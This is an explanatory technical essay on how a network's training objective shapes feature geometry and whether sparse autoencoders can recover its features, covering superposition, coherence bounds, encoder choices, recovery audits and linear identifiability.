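# How the training objective shapes feature geometry and the recovery of features by sparse dictionaries

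## What are features, superposition and sparse dictionaries?

A neural network turns each input into a series of vectors, one layer at a time, and computes its output from the last one. Interpretability research tries to work out what those vectors encode. A standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers developed SAEs mainly on language models that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), and they justified the method with a theory of how networks store information. Neither the method nor the theory includes a term for the network's training objective, the loss that training minimises. This omission may be harmless, or it may mean that both describe one kind of model and that people now apply them well beyond it.

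A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations it computes there. For text there is usually one vector per token, and for images often one per patch. In the smallest GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, each vector has 768 entries. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the patch containing a curved edge. In image networks, some entries, or neurons, each correspond to a single feature, but most neurons in language models do not. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

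So researchers began to analyze directions instead of individual neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear when each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and features present with strengths x₁, x₂, … together produce the vector x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. The strengths can be any function of the input, but the map from strengths to vector must be linear. This format is convenient for a network whose layers begin with a linear map, because a neuron in the next layer can detect a feature in one step if its weights align with the feature's direction.

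### The linear representation hypothesis

The claim that real networks work this way goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, and people use the name loosely. Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, point out that hardly anyone had defined it formally, and supply a definition, which Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, apply to an image model. A representation h with m entries satisfies the hypothesis if

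h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c

for some dictionary of unit-length directions d₁, …, d_c (the atoms) and some list of strengths z (the code), under three conditions:

- Overcompleteness: c ≫ m, so there are far more atoms than dimensions.
- Near-orthogonality: the absolute cosine between any two different atoms is at most some small ε.
- Sparsity: at most k of the strengths are non-zero, with k ≪ c.

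A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with more than m features has to let some of their directions overlap. Allowing a little overlap makes room for many more features, since the number of directions with pairwise cosines below a fixed ε can grow exponentially with m. But overlap causes crosstalk, because projecting h onto dᵢ to read off feature i also picks up a bit of every other active feature. With k features active at strengths of at most 1, the false signal can reach k times the largest overlap, so sparsity limits crosstalk by keeping k small.

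Fel and colleagues fitted 32,000 atoms to the 768-dimensional representations of DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, with 8 atoms active per patch. The Welch bound, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, implies that the largest overlap among 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions is at least about 0.036. The guaranteed upper limit on crosstalk therefore can't be lower than 8 × 0.036, or roughly 0.29 of a full-strength feature. Typical crosstalk would be smaller, because overlaps of opposite sign partly cancel.

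Near-orthogonality makes features easier to read linearly, but it is not always necessary. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of a "cat" direction and a "happy" direction that overlap. A probe for "cat" recovers the feature exactly if it is perpendicular to "happy" rather than pointing along "cat" itself. When there are more features than dimensions, however, such exact probes cannot exist for every feature at once. Other formal versions drop some of the conditions or separate them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps the sparse sum, with non-negative strengths, and requires only a "well-behaved" matrix of directions. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) treats the linear sum and the surplus of features over dimensions as two separate hypotheses. Separating the conditions matters because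 a new training objective could break one without affecting the others.

### Superposition in a toy model

Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues produced it in a network small enough to draw. The input x is a list of made-up features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W squeezes x down to a shorter vector h = Wx, and the same matrix, transposed, tries to get it back:

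x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here b is a learned bias, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the squared error Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance that the experimenters assign to feature i. Column i of W is the direction of feature i.

When a network has two dimensions for five features of unequal importance, how it arranges them depends on their sparsity. If the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and doesn't represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents the four most important features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

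Shi and colleagues work through the simplest case that explains superposition, which has two features and one dimension. Let each feature independently be 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the network stores one feature and outputs 0 for the other, its expected squared error is p. It could instead store both with opposite signs, as h = f₁ − f₂, and read the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are on, because they cancel to zero and the network misses both, so the expected error is 2p². Storing both therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 for storing both and 0.05 for storing one.

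The pentagon involves the same trade-off. Neighbouring corners have a cosine of 0.31, and corners two steps apart have a cosine of −0.81. If the directions have unit length and one feature is on at strength 1, WᵀWx is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of about −0.31 removes the small positive ones, but it also lowers the correct value to 0.69, which longer directions can partly offset. If two features two steps apart are both on, each gets a value of 0.19 before the bias is added, while the absent feature between them gets 0.62. This error is large, but if each feature is on independently a tenth of the time, two or more are on together for only about 8% of inputs.

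The nonlinearity is essential here. For the same network without the ReLU, the loss has roughly the form

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

in which the left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features and the right-hand sum charges for every overlap, of either sign. In that version an extra feature never pays for itself, however sparse the data.

Much of this depends on the set-up. The network is trained only to copy its input through a bottleneck, so every feature is worth storing in proportion to its importance weight. A classifier's loss rewards only the right label, so it does not encourage the network to store image properties that have no bearing on the label. The toy features are also independent, unlike real ones, and correlated features can form quite different shapes. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The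 geometry varies with the loss even among toy models. Shi and colleagues note that a related model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block of shared dimensions in cases where the ReLU model forms small polygons and polyhedra.

Bricken and colleagues give a more specific reason to worry about the loss. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each of which determines a different next token. The loss is cross-entropy, which language models train on. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise assigns equal probability to the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, for a loss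 of ln 2, about 0.69. The neuron that fires for two features therefore gives a lower loss, even though there is no superposition. Under squared error, they argue, the two solutions can tie, and in some cases the one-feature neuron is better. This thought experiment covers only one neuron and leaves open how feature directions are arranged, but in it, changing the loss changes which representation is best.

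### Four training objectives

Four objectives account for most of the models to which people now apply sparse dictionaries.

- Next-token prediction: the model gives a probability to every possible next token of a text, and training raises the probability of the one that came; GPT-2 is an example.
- Classification: the model picks one label from a fixed list for each input, and training raises the probability of the correct label; InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection, is an example.
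- Contrastive learning: training pulls together the vectors of two inputs that belong together and pushes apart those of inputs that do not; CLIP, which pairs images with their captions, is an example.
- Masked prediction: training hides part of the input, and the model fills it in from what remains; BERT, which fills in missing words, is an example.

Of these objectives, masked prediction for images is the closest to the toy model's, because masked autoencoders commonly use squared error on the hidden patches. It differs in that the model must infer content it has not seen. Next-token prediction, classification and BERT's version of masked prediction all use cross-entropy over a list of options. CLIP's loss depends only on the angles between final vectors.

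Some models also combine objectives. E5 and BGE, two families of text-embedding models, start from a pretrained language model and are then trained contrastively, so an unusual property of their features could come from either stage. DINOv2 learns largely by self-distillation, which is not on the list. In self-distillation, a network learns to match the outputs of a slowly changing copy of itself.

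### The sparse autoencoder

If a trained network does store its features as a sparse sum of directions, then finding them is a matter of factoring its representations, and the SAE is a cheap way to try. In the version of Bricken and colleagues, an encoder turns the representation h into a code and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_e(h − b_d) + b_e)

ĥ = Dz + b_d

The columns of D are the atoms, W_e and b_e are the encoder's weights and bias, and b_d is an offset that both halves share. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

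‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error. The term ‖z‖₁, the sum of the absolute strengths, favors codes that are mostly zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the squared term. The atoms have unit length because training could otherwise reduce ‖z‖₁ by lengthening the atoms and lowering the strengths to match.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) used an even simpler form in which the encoder is the decoder's transpose, much like the toy model run in reverse. Later variants mostly change how the code becomes sparse. TopK, for instance, keeps the k largest strengths for each input and sets the rest to zero, which avoids the penalty's known side effect of pulling every strength down a little.

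Bricken and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and tried dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 atoms. They chose such a weak method partly because a stronger sparse-coding algorithm might find features that the network itself, with its one linear map and one nonlinearity per layer, cannot use.

The design includes two of the hypothesis's three conditions, since the dictionary usually has more atoms than dimensions and the penalty makes the code sparse. The loss has no term for the third condition, near-orthogonality, but the encoder relies on it. The encoder makes a single linear pass and then cuts off at zero, so it separates features well only when their directions interfere little.

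The SAE's loss also doesn't refer to the features the network uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat recovery of the underlying structure as a separate outcome from reconstruction and sparsity, one that requires further conditions. An SAE will produce a dictionary for almost any set of vectors, including one to which the hypothesis does not apply.

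### Anisotropy and coherence

The literature measures two geometric properties that are easy to confuse. Anisotropy is how unevenly the representations spread over the available directions, and coherence is how much the dictionary's atoms overlap.

The oldest measure of anisotropy for modern language models is the average cosine between the representations of randomly chosen words. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that it was about 0.6 in the middle layers of GPT-2 and almost 1 in the last, and concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone. *IsoScore* (Rudman et al., 2021) objects that isotropy depends only on the covariance, whereas the average cosine also depends on the mean. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) explains that the average cosine approaches 1 when the mean is far from the origin and is 0 for centred data, however the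 vectors are spread around their mean.

Other measures therefore use the variance around the mean. Let p₁, p₂, … be the shares of the total variance along the principal directions. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), and the participation ratio is 1/Σ pᵢ². Both range from 1, when all the variance lies along one direction, to the number of dimensions, when the variance is spread evenly.

Coherence is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, the quantity that near-orthogonality keeps below ε. Because it is a maximum, one duplicated pair in a dictionary of thousands can raise it to nearly 1. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses a measure less sensitive to a single pair, the average of each direction's largest overlap with any other. Coherence also ignores sign, so the toy model's opposite pairs score the maximum of 1, even though their interference added little to the loss because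 they were opposite.

Representations can lie in a narrow cone even when their features do not overlap. Suppose there are three dimensions and the atoms are the three axes, so that coherence is 0. One feature is always on at strength 10, and each of the other two is on at strength 1 half the time, independently. Every representation is then (10, 0 or 1, 0 or 1), and any two have a cosine of at least 0.99, which is an extremely narrow cone by Ethayarajh's measure. If the strong feature varies between 5 and 15, the variance is also concentrated along its axis. The pentagon shows the opposite case. If exactly one feature is on at a time, at strength 1, and all five are equally common, the representations are spread evenly around the origin even though the atoms overlap heavily.

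| Atoms and codes | Average cosine | Effective rank | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three axes; one feature always at 10, two at 0 or 1 | 0.995 | 2.0 of 3 | 0 |
| Three axes; one feature at 5 or 15, two at 0 or 1 | 0.99 | 1.1 of 3 | 0 |
| Pentagon; one feature on at a time | 0 | 2.0 of 2 | 0.81 |

Whether activations form a narrow cone or a well-spread cloud is therefore no evidence of whether their features overlap. Anisotropy can still make it harder for an SAE to find the features. In the top row it does no damage, because the offset b_d absorbs the constant part. In the middle row the strong feature carries 98% of the variance, so an SAE could rebuild the data almost perfectly with one atom and never find the other two features.

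Anisotropy tends to vary with the training objective, but only loosely. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured nineteen text encoders and found that contrastive ones mostly spread their variance evenly, while plain language models mostly concentrated it in a few directions. The exceptions were E5-Mistral, which concentrated its variance despite being contrastive, and multilingual BERT, a plain language model that did not.

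### Use beyond language models

This matters because researchers now apply both SAEs and the hypothesis to models that aren't trained to predict the next token. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), a paper on vision models, states the hypothesis for the activations of foundation models in general, without mentioning how they were trained. Fel and colleagues took it as a working baseline for DINOv2, but found that the dictionary was less orthogonal than the ideal and that the representations looked partly dense. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE, which removes language identity from the vectors of multilingual-e5, a contrastive text-embedding model, so that a search finds documents on the right topic whatever their language. Biologists have trained SAEs on protein models such as ESM-2, which learns by filling in hidden amino acids.

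A misleading dictionary can do more harm in such fields than in language, because researchers cannot check an atom's label simply by reading the input. Shi and colleagues describe a study of models of single-cell gene activity in which 29% to 59% of the SAE's atoms matched entries in biological databases. But in data from experiments that had suppressed individual genes, only 3 of the 48 gene regulators tested produced a response specific to their targets. They also cite a study of PatchTST, a network that forecasts time series, in which a wider dictionary changed performance by 0.214% on average and large parts of it never became active. Its author concluded that competitive forecasting does not need superposition, at least in that model and at the one site he examined.

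## When can a sparse dictionary recover a model's features, and how is that checked?

Recovering a network's features means learning their directions (the dictionary) and working out which features are active in a given representation, and how strongly (the code). A sparse autoencoder attempts both at once. Most of the exact results concern the easier problem of finding the code when the dictionary is already known. They also matter when the dictionary has to be learned from the representations alone, because learning the right directions is little use if the code is still ambiguous.

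### When a representation has only one sparse code

Suppose a representation had two different codes, each with at most k active atoms. Subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k atoms that adds up to zero. In that combination, the other atoms would have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient. There are at most 2k − 1 of them, and each overlaps with it by at most μ, the dictionary's coherence. Their combined overlap is too small if (2k − 1)μ is below 1. So a code with k active atoms is the only one that sparse whenever

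k < (1 + 1/μ)/2

This guarantee is a classical result from signal processing. How far it reaches depends on how small μ can be, and for c atoms in m dimensions the Welch bound sets a floor:

μ ≥ √((c − m)/(m(c − 1)))

Fel and colleagues' DINOv2 dictionary has 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, so the lowest possible μ is 0.036. Even at that value, the guarantee covers at most 14 active atoms. They used 8 per patch, which the guarantee covers only if μ is below 0.067. Real dictionaries are unlikely to come close to the minimum, since even random directions overlap much more.

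| Dictionary | Coherence μ | Active atoms covered |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, at the Welch bound | 0.036 | 14 |
| 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions | about 0.2 | 2 |
| Any dictionary with this coherence | 0.3 | 2 |
| Three directions in a plane, 120° apart | 0.5 | 1 |
| The toy model's pentagon | 0.81 | 1 |
| An opposite pair | 1 | 0 |

The toy model correctly recovers either feature of an opposite pair when only one feature is on, which seems to contradict the bottom row. The bottom row is stricter because the guarantee allows negative strengths, so a strength of 1 on one atom of the pair gives the same vector as −1 on the other. SAE codes are non-negative, which removes that ambiguity.

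Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues illustrate the same point with colours in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026). They assign red, green and blue to three directions in a plane, 120° apart. Equal amounts of all three cancel, so a dark red (one third red, no green or blue) gets the same vector as a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue). The guarantee covers only one active atom here, but because the amounts are non-negative, every colour has its own vector if at most two of the three can be present.

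The guarantee is also pessimistic because it depends on the single worst pair of atoms. The Babel function, which is the largest total overlap between one atom and any r others, is less sensitive to one bad pair. With r = 2k − 1, it can replace (2k − 1)μ in the argument above. Another condition, called restricted isometry, requires every small set of atoms to behave almost like perpendicular directions. As Shi and colleagues explain, it allows a number of active atoms nearly proportional to m, whereas coherence can certify only about √m in a large dictionary. Suitable random matrices satisfy restricted isometry, but we can't assume that a trained network's directions do.

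### Reading the code in one step

Even if the right code is unique, an SAE's encoder may not compute it, because the encoder applies only one linear map and then a cut-off. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse when this is enough, assuming that each feature's activation is either 0 or 1 and that the encoder's rows are the feature directions.

Suppose k features are on, all with the same strength. Crosstalk gives an absent feature a score of at most kμ, while a feature that is on scores at least 1 − (k − 1)μ. A threshold can separate the two if (2k − 1)μ is below 1. This is the classical condition, so the one-step encoder needs nothing stricter. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this limit is exact in the worst case for dictionaries with more than m + 1 atoms and overlaps of equal size.

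Real features vary in strength, which makes one-step recovery harder. If strengths range from 0.1 to 1, a weak feature's score must be distinguishable from the crosstalk of strong ones, and the condition becomes (2k − 1)μ < 0.1. At μ = 0.036, the guarantee covers one active feature instead of 14. The correct code is still unique, because uniqueness doesn't depend on the strengths, but a fixed threshold can no longer be relied on to find it.

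Worst cases may be rare, though. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also prove that if the active features are random and the dictionary is well spread, one step recovers nearly all codes with up to about m/log c active features. This limit is far above √m when m is very large, but its constants are unfavourable. With 32,000 atoms at the Welch bound in 768 dimensions and a 10% chance of error, the limit is an average of fewer than three active features.

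A rough calculation suggests that typical performance is much better than the classical guarantee. For a dictionary of 32,000 random directions in 768 dimensions, the guarantee covers at most two active features. With 8 features active at strength 1, the crosstalk on an absent feature has a standard deviation of about √8 × 0.036, or 0.10. A threshold of one half is almost five standard deviations away, so only about 1.5% of representations would show any false feature, even with 32,000 directions to check. With 12 active features, the average representation would show about one false feature.

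### Learning the dictionary

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether SAE training leads to the true features. Their simplified SAE has no biases or sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the encoder's transpose. The features are independent, each is off with probability S, and their directions form opposite pairs or polygons, as in the toy model. They prove that, under these assumptions, the true directions are an optimal solution.

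Even then, the code can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, two features with opposite directions have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, and the SAE gives 0.2 and 0. In another, three features 120° apart have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE gives 0.3, 0 and 0. Such errors disappear only as S approaches 1, when two features are almost never on together. In that limit, the true directions are also the only optimum if there are as many atoms as features.

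Cui and colleagues conclude that full disentanglement is impossible under realistic sparsity, but their two examples fail for different reasons. In the opposite pair, the network keeps only the difference between the strengths, 0.2, so no method could recover the original 1.0 and 0.8. In the triangle, equal amounts of all three features cancel, so the representation is identical to one with strengths 0.4, 0.2 and 0. That representation still contains two of the features, and the SAE misses one of them.

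Giving the encoder its own weights would not fully solve this. To read the first feature exactly, regardless of which other feature is on, its encoder row would need a dot product of 1 with the first direction and 0 with the other two. No such row exists, because the three directions sum to zero, so their dot products with any row must also sum to zero.

Cui and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions. As the features became sparser, fewer features activated each atom on average. This fits the theory, but the experiment did not measure how sparse the features of real models are.

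The sparsity penalty can also favour a wrong dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed atoms had a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two atoms, for penalty weights up to about 7. The comparison assumes unlimited data, so more data would not have helped. A related problem arises with hierarchical concepts, where the penalty favours an atom that represents both a specific concept and the general one it falls under. Some results are positive, including a recovery guarantee by Chen and colleagues for one SAE variant, but they assume a particular model of how the representations arise.

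### How three encoders read the same vector

In the triangle example, let the three directions be w₁ = (0, 1), w₂ = (0.87, −0.5) and w₃ = (−0.87, −0.5), and assume the dictionary is correct. Strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce h = (0.17, 0.3).

A ReLU encoder scores all atoms in parallel and computes each atom's strength from its own score alone. With the atoms as encoder rows and no bias, the scores are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the code is (0.3, 0, 0). The number of active atoms can therefore vary from input to input, and training controls it only indirectly, through the sparsity penalty.

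A TopK encoder usually applies a ReLU as well. With k = 2 it keeps the scores 0.3 and 0, so here it finds nothing more than the ReLU encoder. Its advantage is that it trains without the penalty that shrinks strengths. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared the two on a toy model that has 8 dimensions and represents 22 of 32 features. With about four atoms active, TopK dictionaries contained a close match for all 22 features, and ReLU dictionaries for 77% of them. Re-optimising the strengths, with the choice of atoms fixed, raised them by 22.5% on average in the ReLU SAE but barely changed the average in TopK.

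Matching pursuit is an older algorithm that works in sequence. *From Flat to Hierarchical* turns it into an SAE encoder, called MP-SAE:

1. Take the representation, minus the offset, as the residual, the part still to be explained.
2. Multiply the residual by every atom and pick the atom with the largest product.
3. Add that product to the atom's strength, and subtract the atom's contribution from the residual.
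4. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In the example, the first round picks w₁ with strength 0.3, which leaves a residual of (0.17, 0). The inner product of this residual with w₂ is 0.15, so the second round picks w₂, the feature that both other encoders missed. The third round adds 0.075 to the strength of w₁, and the fourth adds 0.0375 to that of w₂. The strengths approach 0.4 and 0.2, the best available answer. Each round is linear in the residual, but the residual depends on which atoms were picked earlier, so the procedure can recover features from arrangements that no single linear map with a cut-off can handle. It needs one pass over the dictionary per round instead of one in total.

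The choice of encoder also affects the dictionary that training produces. *From Flat to Hierarchical* compared encoders on four image models (SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard vision transformer), with 25 times as many atoms as dimensions. At equal sparsity, MP-SAE reconstructed the activations of all four models more accurately than the other SAEs. Its atoms overlapped more across the whole dictionary, as measured by the Babel function, but the atoms active on the same input overlapped less. Because overlap depends partly on the encoder, a comparison between training objectives can be misleading unless the encoder stays the same.

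Better reconstruction is weak evidence that MP-SAE finds truer features. In a synthetic benchmark that Shi and colleagues review, matching-pursuit encoders reconstructed well but recovered the known features poorly. They reduced the error by exploiting chance overlaps between the true directions. Bricken and colleagues chose a weak encoder out of concern that a strong one may find structure the network does not use, and this result bears out that concern. *From Flat to Hierarchical* doesn't present MP-SAE as a superior design, and warns that MP-SAE's greedy choices may suit some kinds of features badly.

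### Ways of judging recovery

The most direct test is to generate representations from a known set of directions, train a dictionary on them and look for an atom close to each direction, often with a minimum cosine of 0.8 or 0.9. Shi and colleagues describe one such test by Korznikov and colleagues, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and as many atoms. Two SAE variants, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had an atom with a cosine above 0.8. On the same kind of data, plain TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. BatchTopK differs from TopK mainly in fixing the average number of active atoms over a batch instead of the number for each input, so a small change in the method can determine whether nearly all the directions are recovered or almost none.

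Recovery scores also depend on the matching rule. Some studies let one atom match several features, while others require one-to-one pairs. Some ignore the sign of the cosine. A given cosine threshold is also easier to pass by chance in fewer dimensions. For 32,000 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the best accidental match to a given direction has a cosine of only about 0.15. For 128 random atoms in 8 dimensions, there is an 11% chance that at least one has a cosine above 0.9.

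For real models nobody knows the true directions, so dictionaries are usually judged by how well they reconstruct the representation, measured by R². R² is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the total variance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. It is easy to compute, but a high R² doesn't show that the dictionary has recovered the features. Errors in the code don't lower R² if they cancel in the representation, as equal errors on all three triangle features do. R² also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, which is a problem for strongly anisotropic representations. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary in which Braun and colleagues found 593 atoms clustered around one high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output.

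In Bal's toy model, raising k from 4 to 13 made TopK dictionaries better at reconstruction but worse at recovering features. Reconstruction error fell by a factor of about 34, while the share of represented features with a close match fell from 100% to 11%, no better than random atoms would do. On average, fewer than two of the toy model's features are active at once, so a dictionary with k = 13 can fit each vector using many more atoms than there are active features.

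Another check is to retrain the dictionary from a different random seed and see whether the same atoms come back. Shi and colleagues report that when Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, 94% of the atoms in the first had a counterpart in the second with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the recurring atoms carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable atoms tended to lie in subspaces that were stable across seeds, as if the runs used different axes for the same plane.

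An atom's instability across training runs is a good reason to distrust it, but stability does not prove that the atom is right. Two runs can agree because they share a bias, such as the penalty's preference for splitting features, or because they had the same starting point. Brzozowski and Chung traced the reported stability of one design, the archetypal SAE, to using the same starting point in every run. With independent starting points, the design's constraint gave no advantage.

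Causal tests intervene on the model, either by ablation, which sets an atom's strength to zero where it is active, or by steering, which forces the atom on where it is inactive. If the atom matches a feature the network uses, the related output should change and other outputs should stay mostly the same. These tests need a baseline, such as a dictionary of random directions or an SAE trained on an untrained network, because an intervention can have the expected effect even if the dictionary has learned nothing about the model. Interpretability scores also often disagree with one another.

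### Atoms that match but never fire

Bal's audit applies causal tests to atoms that had already passed the geometric test. It uses the toy model with 22 represented features and two TopK dictionaries of 128 atoms each, a good one (k = 4) and a deliberately degraded one (k = 13). For each feature, the audit selects the atom with the largest absolute cosine similarity to it, and counts the feature as recovered if that value is at least 0.90.

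For the ablation test, Bal uses inputs in which only the target feature is on, sets the matched atom to zero, and passes the result through the toy model's output layer. The score is the drop in the target feature's output divided by the average change in the other features' outputs. The steering test starts from inputs without the target feature and forces the atom on. Bal also records how often the atom fires when the feature is present, and calls the match causally inert if the atom never fires in 500 samples.

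In the first run, ablating an atom of the good dictionary typically changed the target feature about 169 times as much as it changed the other features. Still, 2 of its 22 matches were inert, though both had cosines above 0.9999. In the degraded dictionary, 17 of 22 (77%) were inert. These 17 are best matches of any quality, and the body of the paper identifies only one of them, with a cosine of 0.92, as above the recovery bar. The abstract wrongly describes all 17 as having passed it.

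A second run, with stricter control over numerical randomness, gives a cleaner comparison:

| Dictionary | Features matched at 0.90 or above | Of these, inert | Median ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (k = 4) | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) | 134 |
| Degraded (k = 13) | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) | 68 |

The degraded dictionary matched 18 features this time, whereas the earlier experiments with k = 13 averaged about 2 or 3. With one seed per dictionary, the percentages are too unstable to use as general rates. The finding that some near-perfect matches never fire is much better established, because it recurred in both runs and has a simple explanation.

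All five inert matches in the second run come from opposite pairs. In the good dictionary, for example, features 1 and 8 have almost exactly opposite directions, and both have atom 78 as their best match. The atom always fires for feature 1 but never for feature 8, because its score for feature 8 is negative and the encoder sets negative scores to zero. The match to feature 8 looks perfect only because the audit, following common practice, ignores the sign of the cosine. Forcing the atom to a negative strength raises feature 8's output very selectively, but the SAE never produces a negative strength itself.

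A signed cosine would have exposed these five cases without any intervention. The cases do not prove that the dictionary lacks feature 8, because the audit tests only the single best match for each feature, and an atom with a slightly lower cosine and the correct sign might have passed. Atom 78 cannot help reconstruct feature 8 with a positive strength, so if the SAE does reconstruct it, it must use other atoms.

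Bal then tried the method on a published SAE for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 83 concepts such as astronomy, law and beekeeping. Since the true directions are unknown, he estimated each one as the difference between the average representations of eight prompts with the concept and eight without, and lowered the matching threshold to 0.5. Only 7 concepts had a match, and 1 of the 7 matches was inert. One atom was the nearest match for 8 unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Its cosines with them had both signs and ranged from 0.30 to 0.70 in absolute value. The atom might represent something that all these prompts share, or the estimated directions might be poor, and we can't tell which from Bal's results. Seven matches are also too few to estimate how common inert atoms are in a real language model.

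## What does the training loss fix about a representation, and what does it leave free?

Nobody knows the true feature directions of a real model, but we can work out mathematically how far its training loss determines them. If two networks make identical predictions but arrange their features differently, the loss alone cannot explain either arrangement.

### One formula for four objectives

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that next-token prediction, classification, contrastive learning and masked-token prediction all fit one formula. The model computes a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for each possible target. It then gives target y the probability

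p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ_{y′} exp(f(x)·g(y′))

This is a softmax over dot products, and training raises the probability of the correct target. The objectives differ in what x and y are and in which alternatives the sum in the denominator includes.

| Objective | Input x | Target y | Alternatives in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction (GPT-2) | the text so far | the next token | the whole vocabulary |
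| Classification | an image | its label | all labels |
| Masked-token prediction (BERT) | text with gaps | a hidden token | the whole vocabulary |
| Contrastive learning (CLIP) | an image | its caption | the captions in the same batch |

In the first three rows, g(y) is an entry in a table of learned weights. In contrastive learning, a second network computes g(y), so the number of possible targets has no fixed limit. CLIP also scales its vectors to unit length and multiplies their dot product by a learned constant.

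Masked prediction of pixels does not fit the formula, because its squared-error loss involves no list of candidates. The decoder is a more important difference. In the shared formula, f(x) affects the prediction only through dot products, but a masked autoencoder passes its encoder's output through several more layers. A different encoder could distort the representation nonlinearly, and a matching decoder could undo the distortion without raising the loss. If the decoder were a single linear map with independent columns, squared error would constrain the representation about as tightly as the softmax does.

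### Why equal predictions imply a linear map

Take two models, (f, g) and (f′, g′), that both use m dimensions and give every target the same probability for every input. Roeder and colleagues' proof has four steps:

1. Pick two targets, a and b. In the ratio p(a | x)/p(b | x) the sum cancels, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).
2. The two models have equal probabilities, so f′(x)·(g′(a) − g′(b)) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).
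3. Do this for m pairs of targets, and make the differences the columns of two square matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = Af(x), where A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every input.

This property is called linear identifiability. If the vectors f(x) also span all m dimensions, the differences between target vectors change by A⁻ᵀ, the inverse transpose of A. Roeder and colleagues state a stronger version, in which a linear map relates the target vectors themselves. This is false in general, because adding the same vector to every g(y) changes no probability. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in *All or None* by stating the result for differences.

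Step 4 depends on the diversity condition, which requires m independent differences and therefore at least m + 1 targets. Language models meet this easily, but many classifiers cannot.

| Model | Dimensions | Targets | Most directions the loss can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | about 50,000 tokens | 768 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet classifier | 768 | 1,000 labels | 768 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet classifier | 2,048 | 1,000 labels | 999 |

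In ResNet-50, at least 1,049 directions have no effect on the comparison between labels. The network could store any information along them, in any format, without changing its predictions.

Marconato and colleagues show that an invertible linear map still relates the parts of the two models' representations that affect the predictions, even when the diversity condition fails or the models have different widths. These parts have the same number of dimensions in both models, while the rest can differ nonlinearly.

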